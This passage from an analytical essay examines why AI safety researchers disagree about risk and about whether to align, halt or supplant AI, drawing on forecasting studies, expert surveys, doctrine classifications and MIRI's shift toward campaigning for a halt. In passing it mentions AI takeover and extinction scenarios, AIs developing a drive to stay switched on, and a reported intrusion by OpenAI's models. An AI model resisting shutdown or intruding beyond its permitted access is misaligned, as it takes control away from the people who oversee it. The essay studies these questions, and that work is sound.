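which is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, the forecaster starts at 0.244. That becomes 0.101 if the event happens and 0.264 if it doesn't, an expected value of 0.232. The crux therefore removes about 5% of the uncertainty. Seeing the future in a crystal ball would remove all of it. Moving from 25% to 6.2% sounds dramatic, but four times out of five the forecaster only moves up a little.

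That example is typical of a concerned participant's best question. The median sceptic's best question removed nearly 10% of their uncertainty, although they had much less to begin with.

Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should expect their views to come once a question is answered. The highest-scoring question was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities. The typical pair on this question were a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows to about 30 points, because the concerned participant becomes much more worried and the sceptic barely moves. If they don't, it shrinks to about 19. With a 22% chance of the first case, a compromise between the pair's own estimates, the expected gap is about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, apparently because they score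 disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which the question reduces it by 5.35%.

So the two groups would move closer together on the best crux mainly if the event described in the question doesn't happen. In July 2026, an intrusion by OpenAI's models matched at least part of that description. Such an event could alarm both groups and still leave them further apart.

AI's progress in mathematics helped persuade Patel to shorten his forecast, but the participants had said in advance that such results would hardly change their view of the risk. This makes sense if the dispute is about what goals AI will have, or how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, rather than how intelligent it will be.

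### Risk is not strategy

Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement about risk but didn't ask participants whether to align, stop or supplant AI. Their closest question was about a pause, and the resulting estimates roughly resemble h and b in the decision model. The median concerned participant put the chance of an enforced pause at 5% and expected much less risk in a world that had one. These estimates don't show whether participants wanted a pause, or how much the pause itself would reduce risk, since people who could agree on one might also be more careful in other ways.

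Their comments suggest that a risk estimate can be a poor guide to policy. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die and a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". In the model, the two risks can call for different responses, because at 1% risk a halt can gain at most one percentage point, so even a small loss from a failed attempt could rule it out. People who think like this sceptic ask whether the risk is acceptable at all, and once they decide it isn't, its exact size hardly affects their strategy.

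The definition of catastrophe also leaves out some of what divides safety researchers, since it excludes an AI takeover that leaves most people alive. In a comment on a summary of the study, Ryan Greenblatt said the focus on extinction was potentially misleading because he thinks extinction is perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

### What surveys have asked

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives more direct evidence of how beliefs relate to strategy. Field asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AGI and how strongly they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought others overstated the risks and tended to want AGI sooner. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

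Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, while those who never wanted AGI gave it 1.8. This difference could arise because beliefs about control decide strategy, but it could also arise because people first decided how they felt about AGI and then agreed with whatever supported that feeling.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The term means that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew such terms were more worried, but the correlations were weak, and worried people are also more likely to read about safety. Field also had each respondent read a short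 text, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. The sceptics in the 2023 study had studied the arguments for weeks and remained sceptical. Ignorance may explain some indifference to AI risk, but probably not much of the disagreement between people who work on it.

Field's survey is weak evidence about those people, because only about one in ten of the invited experts replied and only around ten respondents were safety researchers. Most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", an answer that could be chosen by someone who wants to align AI slowly, halt it for 20 years or enhance humans first.

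The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey in which a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. This comparison is close to how the sceptic thinks about acceptable risk. But the respondents included former officials and retired officers rather than alignment researchers, and people who find a risk intolerable may still disagree on how to respond.

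No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a large group of safety researchers both what they believe about the main points of disagreement and whether they favour aligning, stopping or supplanting AI. Other evidence comes from what people have written and from the few who have changed which strategy they favour.

### Three doctrines

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort experts by what they expect to happen:

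- Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first can control it and will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
- Under the extinction doctrine, superintelligence will be just as powerful, but nobody will be able to control it.
- Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the existing economic and political order. (This has nothing to do with supplanting AI.)

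The dominance and extinction doctrines differ mainly over whether people will solve alignment in time, and a researcher's view on that could decide whether they favour racing or stopping. Amadori and colleagues expect the doctrines to lead to different policies, but they classify published statements and don't test whether the beliefs cause the policies. Two of them, including Andrea Miotti, work for ControlAI, which campaigns for stopping.

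Some important people don't fit a single doctrine. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei's writing on competition with China under dominance, his 10–25% estimate of catastrophe under extinction, and his essay on AI's benefits under replacement. They admit that many experts hedge between doctrines. Amodei's case still fits poorly with a theory in which doctrine determines strategy, because he runs one of the companies whose strategy most needs explaining.

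They also repeat a list of risk estimates that puts Yudkowsky above 95%, Dan Hendrycks at 80%, Christiano at 50%, Amodei at 10–25% and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, at zero. The most worried person on the list wants a shutdown and the least worried opposes one, as the model would predict. The pattern is less clear in the middle of the list. Hendrycks has proposed deterrence by sabotage, while Christiano, whose estimate is lower, wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms. The estimates come from different years and don't all measure the same thing. Even if they were accurate and comparable, they would not include h, the chance that a halt succeeds.

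### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI is a better test because it switched strategies and explained why in the 2024 update that Carlsmith quotes. It worked on alignment theory for most of its history, then in 2023 made campaigning for an international halt its priority.

The update gave two main reasons. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction. It also thought ChatGPT had changed the public debate, making governments more likely to act. In the model's terms, MIRI believed that a was very low and h had risen.

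Only the belief about governments was new. MIRI had announced in 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed, and Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If pessimism about alignment were enough to make people campaign for a halt, MIRI would have started sooner. The imaginary pessimist in the model tries for a halt once h passes 4%, so a rise from 2% to 6% would change the pessimist's strategy, even though a halt would remain very unlikely. MIRI published no such numbers, but the order of events is consistent with this kind of change.

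Some of the concerned participants in the 2023 study reacted differently to the same change in public mood. They became less worried because they thought governments might now reduce the risk. Both reactions are reasonable, since a person can be more hopeful about the outcome and more willing to campaign for it.

A less flattering explanation is that MIRI needed something else to do after its research failed, and its leaders were better known as writers than as lobbyists or engineers. That might explain why MIRI looked for a new strategy, and perhaps why it put so much into communication. It doesn't explain why MIRI chose to seek a halt rather than, say, start a different research programme. That choice seems to have depended on what its leaders believed.

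### Employers

A financial interest might lead people who work for AI companies to persuade themselves that building AI is safe. In Field's survey, industry staff agreed most strongly that others overstate catastrophic risk, averaging 3.57, compared with 1.57 for safety researchers. But academics averaged 3.27 without the same financial interest. Industry staff also agreed least strongly that safety work wastes time. The sample included about 18 industry staff, so neither result is strong.

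Tech Brew (2025) reports a slightly larger gap on a question that affects the companies' profits. In industry, 25% of AI researchers thought companies should be free to train on any public data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public. The difference is small and is only indirect evidence about superintelligence.

People also choose employers who share their views. Carlsmith made his case for automating alignment research before he joined Anthropic. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Pay doesn't easily explain why some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence.

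An employer probably influences which options people consider. Someone at a lab can improve its safety work but can't sign a treaty to halt development, so alignment may look like the natural strategy even to a person whose probability estimates would favour a halt.

### Peers and trust in theory

In the 2023 study, the most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate to 1% if superforecasters became much more worried, but would not change it if leading alignment researchers became less worried.

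Rosenberg and colleagues think participants more likely treated a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence, though conformity could also explain the result. Relying on trusted people in this way is sensible, but it lets a community keep its beliefs for a long time because everyone is waiting for everyone else. It also helps explain why whole organisations tend to share a strategy. One of the five named researchers was Christiano, whose warning in November 2026 is unlikely to have made the concerned group less worried.

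The groups also differed in how much they trusted theory. Both gave a 5% chance that careful thinkers would accept a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. Such a solution would cut the median concerned participant's estimate to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Sceptics wanted demonstrations and distrusted arguments with many steps.

Something similar seems to separate people who are worried about AI but disagree about strategy. Yudkowsky and Kosoy rely heavily on arguments about systems that don't exist yet, and both want to stop first. Leike and Barak give more weight to experiments on current models and are more hopeful about alignment. If people's trust in theory shapes how hard they think alignment is, their view of its difficulty is still a crux, but evidence from current models will change it only slowly. Carlsmith and Bostrom are exceptions to the pattern, since both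 are philosophers who reason at length about future AI, yet neither wants to wait for a proof of safety.

Personality might explain some of this. Sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, according to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), the forum summary of the same study. Early readers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. Nobody tested either idea, and doing so would have been hard with 22 participants.

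### Beliefs chosen to fit a strategy

Someone who has already decided to build AI has a motive to believe that alignment is manageable and a halt impossible, while someone campaigning for a halt has a motive to believe the opposite. Rosenberg and colleagues mention such motivated thinking as one possible reason why two months of discussion changed so little.

The beliefs line up suspiciously well. How hard alignment is and whether China would keep a treaty are very different questions, yet people who are optimistic about one are often pessimistic about the other. Amodei, for instance, is optimistic about alignment but not about a halt. There is an innocent explanation, though, which is that governments are more likely to agree to stop AI if it is visibly dangerous. A person who expects alignment to go badly therefore has some reason to expect more from diplomacy.

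The best evidence against motivated thinking is that Pachocki, Carlsmith, and Scher and colleagues have all described serious weaknesses in the plans they support. People who had picked their beliefs to suit a strategy would have little reason to admit such weaknesses, except perhaps that other researchers wouldn't take them seriously otherwise.
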